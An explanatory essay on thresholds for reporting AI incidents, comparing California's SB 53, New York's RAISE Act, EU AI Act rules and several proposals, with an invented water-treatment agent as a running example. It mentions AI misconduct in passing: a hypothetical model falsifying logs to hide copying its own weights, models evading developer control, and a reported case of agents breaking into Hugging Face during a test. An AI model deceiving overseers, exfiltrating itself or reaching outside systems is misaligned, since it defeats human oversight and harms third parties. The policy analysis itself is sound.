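# Warning shots and the threshold for reporting AI incidents

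## What must be reported today, and what a warning shot is

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority that an AI system has caused harm or behaved in a way that could have caused it. The practice is new for the companies that train the most powerful models. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has been phasing in its rules since August 2025. Each law requires companies to report some events but not others, and people disagree about which events companies should have to report.

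A report can record harm, for courts and statistics, or help prevent worse harm later. California's legislators had prevention in mind when they wrote, in the findings that open Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), that timely reports would help the government respond if models with threatening capabilities emerge (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the law requires a report only after a grave event, the authority can prevent a catastrophe only when a lesser event comes first, is grave enough to require a report, and leaves time to act. But if it requires a report of every odd output, the important one may go unread.

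The *reporting threshold* is the condition an event must meet before a developer has to report it. Some people want to keep it high, so that authorities hear about only the most serious incidents. Others would also require reports of near misses. A third group wants someone to track small harms in aggregate, since none of them would justify a report on its own.

### Hazards, near misses and harms

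Suppose a water company lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one) set the dose of caustic soda in a city's drinking water. Caustic soda keeps the water from corroding the pipes, but too much of it burns the throat. The agent sometimes misplaces a decimal point when it reads a sensor. This fault is a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm. One night the agent orders a hundred times the normal dose, and an engineer cancels the order before any water leaves the plant. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Another afternoon, the dose runs slightly high and a few hundred people get itchy skin. Their itching is a *small harm*, which is harm that occurred but is minor in any single case.

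An *incident* is any event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, so the itchy skin qualifies and the cancelled order does not. A *serious incident* is the EU's legal term for an event with certain grave consequences, including a death. If one resident died of burns, the overdose would be a serious incident. A *catastrophe* has no agreed size. In the example, it would be the same agent running the waterworks of fifty cities and making the same mistake in all of them on the same night. Legislators do not always use these terms this way. In California and New York, an event can be a "critical safety incident" even if it harmed nobody.

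An event can be rated on two scales, severity, which is the harm it did, and potential severity, which is the harm it would have done if one or two more things had gone wrong. The cancelled order has a severity of zero and a potential severity of perhaps thousands of lives. The itchy skin has a low severity, and its potential severity depends on the cause. It is high if the misplaced decimal point caused it and low if a worn valve did, because a valve can let through only so much. Severity is easier to write into a statute, since doctors and insurers can establish it afterwards. Potential severity requires judging something that did not happen, and a developer and a regulator may well disagree. Neither scale measures how often a thing happens. If the company's billing software overcharges 200,000 households by two dollars each, no single case is grave or could have become so, but the households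 lose $400,000 in total.

### Warning shots and the two kinds of risk

A *warning shot* is a limited, recoverable AI failure that shows a larger danger of the same kind early enough for people to act on it. The cancelled order is a warning shot if the engineers find the decimal fault, realise that forty-nine other cities run the same agent, and have time to switch it off there.

*Decisive risk* is the risk of catastrophe through one abrupt event. The fifty-city poisoning is an example.

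*Accumulative risk*, a term from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is the risk that many smaller harms will interact, weaken society's resilience and lead to catastrophe. For example, years of wrong bills, false alarms and slight overdoses might make residents distrust their water company so much that they ignore a real alarm.

A *precursor* is a lesser event that shares a cause or a failure sequence with a later disaster. It counts as a precursor even if nobody learned from it at the time, and investigators may recognise it only in hindsight. *Lead time* is the time between a warning and the catastrophe it warns of. Reporting deadlines use up some of that time, so a law that allows fifteen days for a report does little to stop a fault that spreads to other cities in ten.

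### The rules as of December 2026

The two American statutes apply to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including that of its affiliates. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that takes effect in early 2027, according to Infobae (2026).

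| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Yes, except where a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring |
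| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in New York | A critical safety incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | The DIGIT office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link to the system | At once when the link is clear; at most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the member state; for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Yes, though a breach of fundamental-rights law is enough |
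| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, as under Article 73 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories among those providers | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, though a security breach can count without an injury |

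### California's critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large frontier developers must assess this risk and publish how they manage it. The reporting requirement for developers applies instead to *critical safety incidents*, which are events that have already happened.

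Whether a risk is catastrophic depends on what the model is doing as well as on the number of casualties. The model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. If the water agent poisoned sixty people through its decimal error while doing its assigned job, the case would probably fall outside all three. A human who did the same through carelessness might be charged with manslaughter, which is not one of the listed crimes.

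The legislature also left out dangers from information available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

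California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Under one, a developer must report when someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), alters them or copies them out, but only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's strongest model, the developer would not have to report it to California under this part until the theft led to death or injury.

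Another category of reportable incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The legislature did not say whether the actual harm must reach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage before a report is due. The natural reading is that it must, because a risk of mass casualties has not materialised until there are mass casualties. A strict regulator could still argue that an attack that was on course to kill hundreds but killed ten also qualifies.

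The loss-of-control limb has a much lower bar. It applies when loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, so one injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Property damage alone does not count under this limb, however large. The statute does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the limb covers the water agent. An agent that misplaces a decimal point and burns one resident's throat has malfunctioned, but that is not obviously a loss of control, and if it isn't, the developer does not have to report it.

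The deception limb requires no confirmed harm. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A plausible case is a model that falsifies its activity logs so that engineers don't notice it copying its own weights to an outside server. The limb excludes a model that breaks through a barrier openly or deceives only a customer. The deception must also point to a greater mass-casualty risk, which again requires a judgement about potential severity.

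Deception does not count if it occurs in an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", presumably so that laboratories can test for it without reporting every successful test. If a model deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as hacking skill, that would still seem to count. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during such a test in July 2026.

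The emphasis on harm was added by amendment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. One limited "certain categories" of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. The deception category passed without a harm requirement.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not create a general duty to report hazards.

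Members of the public can also file reports, but they cannot obtain the developers' reports because the legislature exempted those from the state's Public Records Act. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

The state also receives some information about potential severity from developers' risk assessments. Large frontier developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries report the developer's own estimates, so they can alert the state to a danger before anything has gone wrong. But a developer need not include an unexpected near miss until its next assessment, and may not have to include it even then.

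### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has the same four categories of incident and the same evaluation exception as California's SB 53, in the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026). A developer has 72 hours to report, starting when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident and, unlike the New York law, does not expressly cover suspected incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described the California law as requiring a report only once an incident has "definitively taken place", but SB 53 does not contain that phrase.

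The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the reasonable-belief rule among the protections that go beyond California's. The rule leads to earlier reports because developers need less proof before they must report, but it doesn't change how severe an incident must be. A developer must report before its investigation ends if it suspects its model has escaped control and killed someone, but it need not report an incident in which it knows its model nearly killed someone, if no deception was involved.

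The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, its definition of a "safety incident" covered several events that caused no harm, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm" (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. A theft of weights could therefore have required a report within 72 hours even if no harm had followed. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced this definition with California's.

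That amendment has also led to confusion between the two legal terms. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm summary, puts the words about materially increased risk in the definition of catastrophic risk, as a condition on a model's evading control. In the statute, those words are in the part of the definition of a critical safety incident that covers deception. The error is small, but confusing the two terms can mislead in practice. A reader who thought the reporting threshold was 50 casualties would conclude that a developer need not report one death, when a single injury from loss of control already requires a report.

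New York's reports go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, whose online portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae. A developer that gives the 24-hour notice to police or a safety agency must still send the office the 72-hour report. An inaccurate answer, a malfunction or a complaint does not automatically qualify as a reportable incident, according to the National Law Review (2026), which advises companies to check each event against the definition and record their conclusion. Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the text from the New York State Senate.

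### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and in most respects sets a lower bar. Article 3(49), as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, even without loss of control or conduct that looks criminal. The American definitions have no counterpart to the fundamental-rights outcome, which a recruitment system could meet by unlawfully screening out women, even if nobody was injured. An event that could have led to one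 of the four outcomes but did not is not a serious incident.

The European Commission's *Article 73* applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of water. Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which the Act elsewhere defines as a breach of EU law that has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. A provider may file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

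This duty has little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so its reporting duty probably takes effect on the same dates. The Commission also missed Article 73's deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance, publishing a draft on 26 September (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025).

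Article 55 covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents, when they carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. It gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms.

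The five-day category includes the unauthorized copying of a model's weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. A signatory would therefore have to report a serious theft of weights even if it injured no one, whereas California's provision on weights would not require that report. The Code mentions near misses only as supporting data. After a serious incident, the signatory adds any pattern of near misses that seems connected with it.

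Under Article 2(8), the EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. An event inside a laboratory involving an unreleased model therefore seems to fall outside the Act's reporting duties. California and New York, by contrast, expect reports about such models, and their incident forms include a question about whether the incident arose from internal use.

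None of these rules would require anyone to report the water company's cancelled overdose. It caused none of the outcomes covered by the European rules and none of the injuries covered by the California and New York laws. The American laws would require a report only if the agent had deceived the frontier developer that built the underlying model, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The deception provision would not apply if the agent had hidden the order only from the water company's engineer, because it would then have deceived a customer rather than the developer.

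## The case for reporting only the gravest incidents

There is a case for not requiring a report of the water company's cancelled overdose. The engineer caught the error and nobody drank the water, so an official reading the report would have to guess how close it came to killing anyone. People who favour a high reporting threshold would rather the government heard about a few plainly grave events and companies dealt with the rest.

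Few people think developers should report only the gravest incidents, but California's legislators moved towards that view in the summer of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a version of the bill that would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. It also covered loss of control that only damaged property, and any case in which a model deceived its developer and defeated the developer's controls, except in a test designed to elicit such deception. By September the legislators had limited reportable thefts to those that caused death or injury, removed property damage from the loss-of-control category, and limited deception to cases that show a materially greater catastrophic risk. They also lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic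 risk from 100 people to 50, which widened the range of dangers large developers must assess, even as the other changes reduced the range of lesser events that must be reported.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. It argued that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and it approved of the focus on large companies. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for governments, gives a fuller argument. The framework limits developers' obligations to four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic chose these because the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly enable it soon. The framework's definition of a critical safety incident mostly follows California's.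 The main exception is the theft of model weights, which a developer would have to report even if nobody was injured.

### Events that are hard to dispute

A grave event usually has a date, a place and identifiable victims. If sixty residents arrive at a hospital with burned throats on the same night, doctors can name the chemical and engineers can trace it to the agent's order. But if one resident has itchy skin, the cause might be a new soap. A regulator and a developer could argue about the cause for months, and a court might never settle it.

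People investigate disasters much more thoroughly than minor harms, so they are more likely to discover an AI model's part in a disaster. Even a disaster can be hard to trace to a model, though. If a terrorist made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, laboratories might identify the pathogen within days, but the police might not find the chat logs for a year.

Numerical thresholds make a legal duty more predictable. A company's lawyer, a regulator and a judge would probably agree on whether more than 50 people had died. In the July version of SB 53, legislators told the state's attorney general to aim for simple criteria when deciding which developers the law covers, ones that developers could check in advance and outsiders could verify. Those instructions concerned companies rather than events, but developers have the same reasons to want a simple test for which events they must report.

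A numerical trigger is less useful while an event is still unfolding. Suppose a model's cyberattack disables the payment systems of several hundred hospitals. The damage might pass $1 billion only after months of cancelled operations and lost records, and the hospitals' insurers might dispute the total. If the duty to report depended on that figure, the 15-day reporting period would start long after a report would have been most useful.

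A reporting threshold can be clear without being high. "Report any unauthorised copying of a model's weights" is about as easy to apply as "report any event that kills more than 50 people", and it covers incidents in which no one dies. Anthropic's treatment of stolen weights shows that a developer can accept such a rule.

### Officials' attention

The next argument is that officials can read only so many reports. California's legislators already require the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers but let it ignore those from the public, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. If developers had to report every malfunction, an important report might wait behind hundreds of trivial ones.

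Suppose ten events in a year are true precursors of a disaster, and an authority can choose between two reporting thresholds.

| Invented figures for one year | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 10,000 | 20 |
| True precursors among them | 10 | 2 |
| Share of reports that are true precursors | 0.1% | 10% |
| True precursors that nobody reports | 0 | 8 |
| Reading time at two hours a report | 20,000 hours | 40 hours |

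A full-time reviewer works about 2,000 hours a year, so the authority would need ten reviewers under the low threshold, whereas one reviewer could finish the year's work in a week under the high threshold.

If the authority can afford only one reviewer, the high threshold is better. Under the low threshold, she can read 1,000 of the 10,000 reports, and if she picks them at random she can expect to find one true precursor. Under the high threshold she would find two. With two reviewers, the expected number is the same under both thresholds, and with ten it is five times as high under the low threshold.

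This assumes that reviewers recognise precursors in the reports they read. A reviewer who has read 999 harmless reports may skim the thousandth. But even if the reviewer with 20 reports recognised both of her precursors, the ten reviewers would find fewer than she did only if they overlooked more than eight of their ten.

Finding the eight extra precursors takes 19,960 hours of reading, or about 2,500 hours each. At $100 an hour, each costs roughly $250,000. That expense would be worthwhile if even one precursor in a hundred led officials to prevent a billion-dollar disaster, but not if officials could do nothing with the information. So the attention argument is strong for a small office with no good way to sort its reports, and weaker for one that can hire more people or ask developers to mark which reports are urgent.

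### Defensive filing and the burden on developers

A broad reporting duty can also lead to *defensive filing*, in which companies report events they consider unimportant, mainly to avoid being punished for not reporting them.

Suppose a report costs a developer $1,000 in staff time and the fine for failing to report is $1 million, the maximum civil penalty in California. Filing is cheaper whenever the chance of a fine is above one in a thousand. If the law requires reports of "any event that could have led to serious harm", a cautious lawyer will think almost any anomaly carries that much risk. She will file when the water agent misreads a sensor by one per cent, and again when it takes four seconds longer than usual to answer a shutdown command. She will also write each report to protect the company, so it may be long but contain little information.

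Vague wording causes much of this problem. A rule that covers every case in which an agent leaves its test environment and enters someone else's computer has a low threshold, but it gives the lawyer less to guess about. Legislators could also excuse a developer that decided in good faith not to report. SB 53 already has a similar exception for false statements about catastrophic risk, if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

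Reports can also take time from the engineers fixing the fault, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. To avoid overburdening start-ups, the committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million in July 2025, which the legislators later raised to $500 million. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from the heavier duties but must still report critical safety incidents. Anthropic's framework would also exempt them from this requirement unless they spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

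Some of the burden comes from states having separate rules. From January 2027, a developer with one critical safety incident may have to file in both California and New York, on different deadlines. Technology groups argue that such differences make compliance too costly, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposed a three-year national "learning period" in a model bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. A single national form would address this complaint whether the reporting threshold were high or low.

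For the largest developers, the cost of writing reports is a weak objection. In the invented example, 10,000 reports at $1,000 each would cost the whole industry $10 million a year. The time reports take from the few engineers who understand a fault may be a more serious problem, because a company can't quickly hire more of them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion became prominent again on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported on the AEGIS Act, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given congressional offices in September. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls,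 according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

These figures are the threshold for a court to halt a model, not for reporting an incident. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model on its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a separate duty in the draft to report critical safety incidents to the department. An independent evaluator that concluded a model posed an imminent risk of the listed kinds would also have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

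Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the figures came directly from California law and that they would not excuse companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. He added that the draft would require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If he is right, the draft's reporting threshold is lower than California's in this respect, because companies would have to report such an incident even if nobody was hurt.

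Critics focused on the power to halt a model. In *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), Mother Jones objected that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That objection goes too far, because the developer would still have reporting, testing and publication duties. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the consultant Neely (2026) made the narrower point that a threshold for blocking a release does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. He also warned that companies tend to propose thresholds they can easily clear.

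Mowshowitz thought the thresholds were too high for reporting as well. He wrote that the July break-in at Hugging Face would not have triggered anything unless it had caused 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This conflicts with Cimino's account, because the agents in that case got into an outside company's systems. Mowshowitz may still be right that no court could have halted the model under the draft.

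There are good reasons to make halting a model harder than reporting an event. If a judge wrongly halts a model that hospitals and water plants use, they may all lose it on the same day, whereas an unnecessary report takes up two hours of an official's time. An official could also abuse the power to halt. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who suggested that someone who distrusts the executive branch might sensibly want to limit its emergency powers. In June 2026, according to CNA, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

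None of this supports a high threshold for reports. If anything, a high threshold for halts makes early reports more valuable. The department would need evidence to persuade a judge that a model is about to kill more than 50 people, and reports of earlier near misses involving the same model might be its best evidence.

A rival federal bill sets a lower reporting threshold. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model as critical safety incidents, even if no one is injured. A federal threshold would matter more if it replaced state thresholds. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting, although the company told lawmakers it would rewrite that part (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its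 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said Anthropic was also studying stricter reporting requirements.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a new legislative outline. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, described his position as a federal minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also proposed risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, and evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such measures could strengthen the case for a high reporting threshold. If an evaluator is present when an agent almost escapes, the authority may learn of it without asking the developer for a report, though that would depend on whether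 the evaluator had to tell the authority.

### What must go right to prevent a catastrophe

A high threshold suits decisive risk better than accumulative risk, because a decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, and so are the lesser disasters that a high threshold would catch. California's legislators moved SB 53 closer to decisive risk when they amended its definition of catastrophic risk. In the July version, the deaths or damage could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but in the final text they must arise from a single incident. If a model stole a million dollars from each of 1,001 companies over a year, the thefts might have met the July definition, but they would probably fall outside the final one unless they counted as one incident.

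Even when a risk is decisive, reporting can prevent the catastrophe only if four things happen. An example of such a catastrophe is the same faulty agent poisoning fifty cities in one night.

1. A lesser event crosses the reporting threshold first (C). The agent poisons one town badly enough to require a report.
2. The developer detects the event and reports it (R). It realises that its model caused the poisoning, and it tells the authority.
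3. The lead time is long enough (T). The report arrives while the other cities can still act.
4. The response works (W). Officials find the cities that run the agent and get them to switch it off.

The probability of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(prevention) = P(C) × P(R | C) × P(T | C, R) × P(W | C, R, T)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(R | C) is the probability that the developer detects and reports the lesser event, given that it has crossed the threshold.

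Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, so the following values are only illustrative:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

Out of 100 such catastrophes, 50 would follow a lesser event that was grave enough to report. Developers would report 30 of those events, and 15 of the reports would come in time for officials to act, which would prevent six catastrophes. Preventing six may well be worth the cost of a reporting system, but most of the protection would have to come from other measures.

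A high threshold is weakest on the first condition. If the first event grave enough to report is the catastrophe itself, P(C) is zero, and prompt reports and capable officials cannot make up for it. Supporters who rely on a high threshold to prevent catastrophe therefore assume that a smaller disaster will come first.

A lower threshold makes the first condition easier to meet, but it might make the fourth harder. Suppose it raises P(C) from 0.5 to 0.9. If the other values stay the same, the probability of prevention rises from 0.06 to 0.108. But if the extra reports overwhelm officials and cut their chance of responding well from 0.4 to 0.2, the probability of prevention is 0.054, slightly worse than under the high threshold. The attention argument therefore depends on how much the response worsens. With these values, the lower threshold is still better as long as the chance of a good response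 stays above about 0.22.

The four probabilities also depend on one another. A catastrophe that builds slowly is more likely than a sudden one to produce a lesser event first, and also more likely to leave time for a response. So an analyst can't take the average for each condition from a different set of disasters and multiply the averages.

### Emergency response and accountability

Supporters of a high threshold can reply that reports also help people respond to incidents that weren't prevented. If the agent has just poisoned a city, a prompt report means doctors know which chemical to treat for and waterworks staff know which valve to close. This could save lives even if there was no warning beforehand. The committee made a similar point about SB 53's 24-hour notice, arguing that police and other authorities may be able to respond in ways the Office of Emergency Services cannot.

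The committee's example shows how a threshold based on harm can get in the way of this purpose. The committee imagined a developer discovering that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. The police would want a call at that point. But if nobody has released the weapon, it has injured no one, and the case doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories of critical safety incident. The developer might call the police anyway, but SB 53 may not require it to.

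A dated report can later help hold a company accountable. It makes it harder for the company to claim that it knew nothing, and the attorney general can use it to ask whether the company followed its own safety framework. Injured people may benefit less because they cannot obtain the report. Someone with a burned throat would probably have to sue the developer to find out what it knew. Amodei's outline would still allow such lawsuits, because companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they had followed the new safety rules.

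Neither purpose requires advance warning, so both are good reasons to require reports of grave events even if P(C) is zero, but neither is a reason to leave out near misses. Doctors would still get the call about the poisoned city if the law also required a report of the cancelled overdose. The extra reports could delay that call, but a separate emergency line, like the 24-hour notice to the police, could largely avoid the delay.

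## The case for reporting near misses, and what it costs

When the engineer cancelled the overdose, the water company learned that its agent sometimes misplaces a decimal point. It would have learned the same thing if the overdose had poisoned the city. People who want developers to report near misses argue that a fault is just as dangerous when somebody happens to catch it, so the duty to report should depend on the harm an event could have done as well as the harm it did.

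A plane crash in 1974 shows what can happen when reports of near misses aren't shared. On 1 December the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). A rule that required reports only of deaths and injuries would not have helped, because the earlier flight landed safely.

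Near misses are also far more common than disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that looked only at the incidents that caused major harm would have ignored nearly all of its evidence, although how much harmless incidents reveal about serious ones varies between industries.

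Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that if a law requires reports only of massive damage or loss of life, officials will mostly hear about events they already know about. They also object to laws that require a developer to report an event only if it showed deception or a greater risk of catastrophe, because officials often need the report to determine whether it did.

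Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. This includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. The broad word "unexpected" could lead developers to file reports just to protect themselves. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to adjust the definition as it learns which reports are useful.

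### The GovAI proposal

Zaheed Kara proposes a broader reform in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. Two of Kara's seven recommendations would change what developers must report, extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

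Three more proposals are meant to help find out what happened. Kara wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The other two are meant to encourage candid reports and make use of them. Governments would try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

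Kara's best evidence is that people learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies' own announcements, the companies that the agents broke into, and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet their state's threshold.

The recommendation on internal use matters because developers often run their most capable models for months before releasing them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a mandatory regime that starts only after deployment. Under such a regime, a developer could see an unreleased model escape from a test and not be required to report it.

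### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew on these cases and earlier research to define seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The table compares California's law on these dimensions with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976.

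| Dimension | ASRS | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Early warning, with some accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, to NASA | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services; the public may also report |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazards and unsafe events, including near misses | Mostly actual harm |
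| Enforcement | Voluntary, with limited immunity for reporters | Mandatory, with fines of up to $1 million |
| Anonymity | Confidential; NASA later deletes the reporter's name | The state knows the developer, but the public cannot obtain the report |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, research, a newsletter and a public database | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

The goal of a reporting system affects most other choices about its design. A system for learning needs people to admit their mistakes, while a system for accountability needs to penalise those mistakes. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, since people tend not to report their own mistakes if they expect a fine. They suggest that a government with both goals may need two systems.

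In the industries studied, legal duties to report generally apply to severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. Kara's proposal to make near-miss reporting mandatory for AI would therefore be unusual, but there is a good reason to try it. Aviation has many thousands of potential reporters, so ASRS still works if half of them never file. Only a few companies train frontier models, so if one of the largest doesn't report, the authority loses much of its information about near misses.

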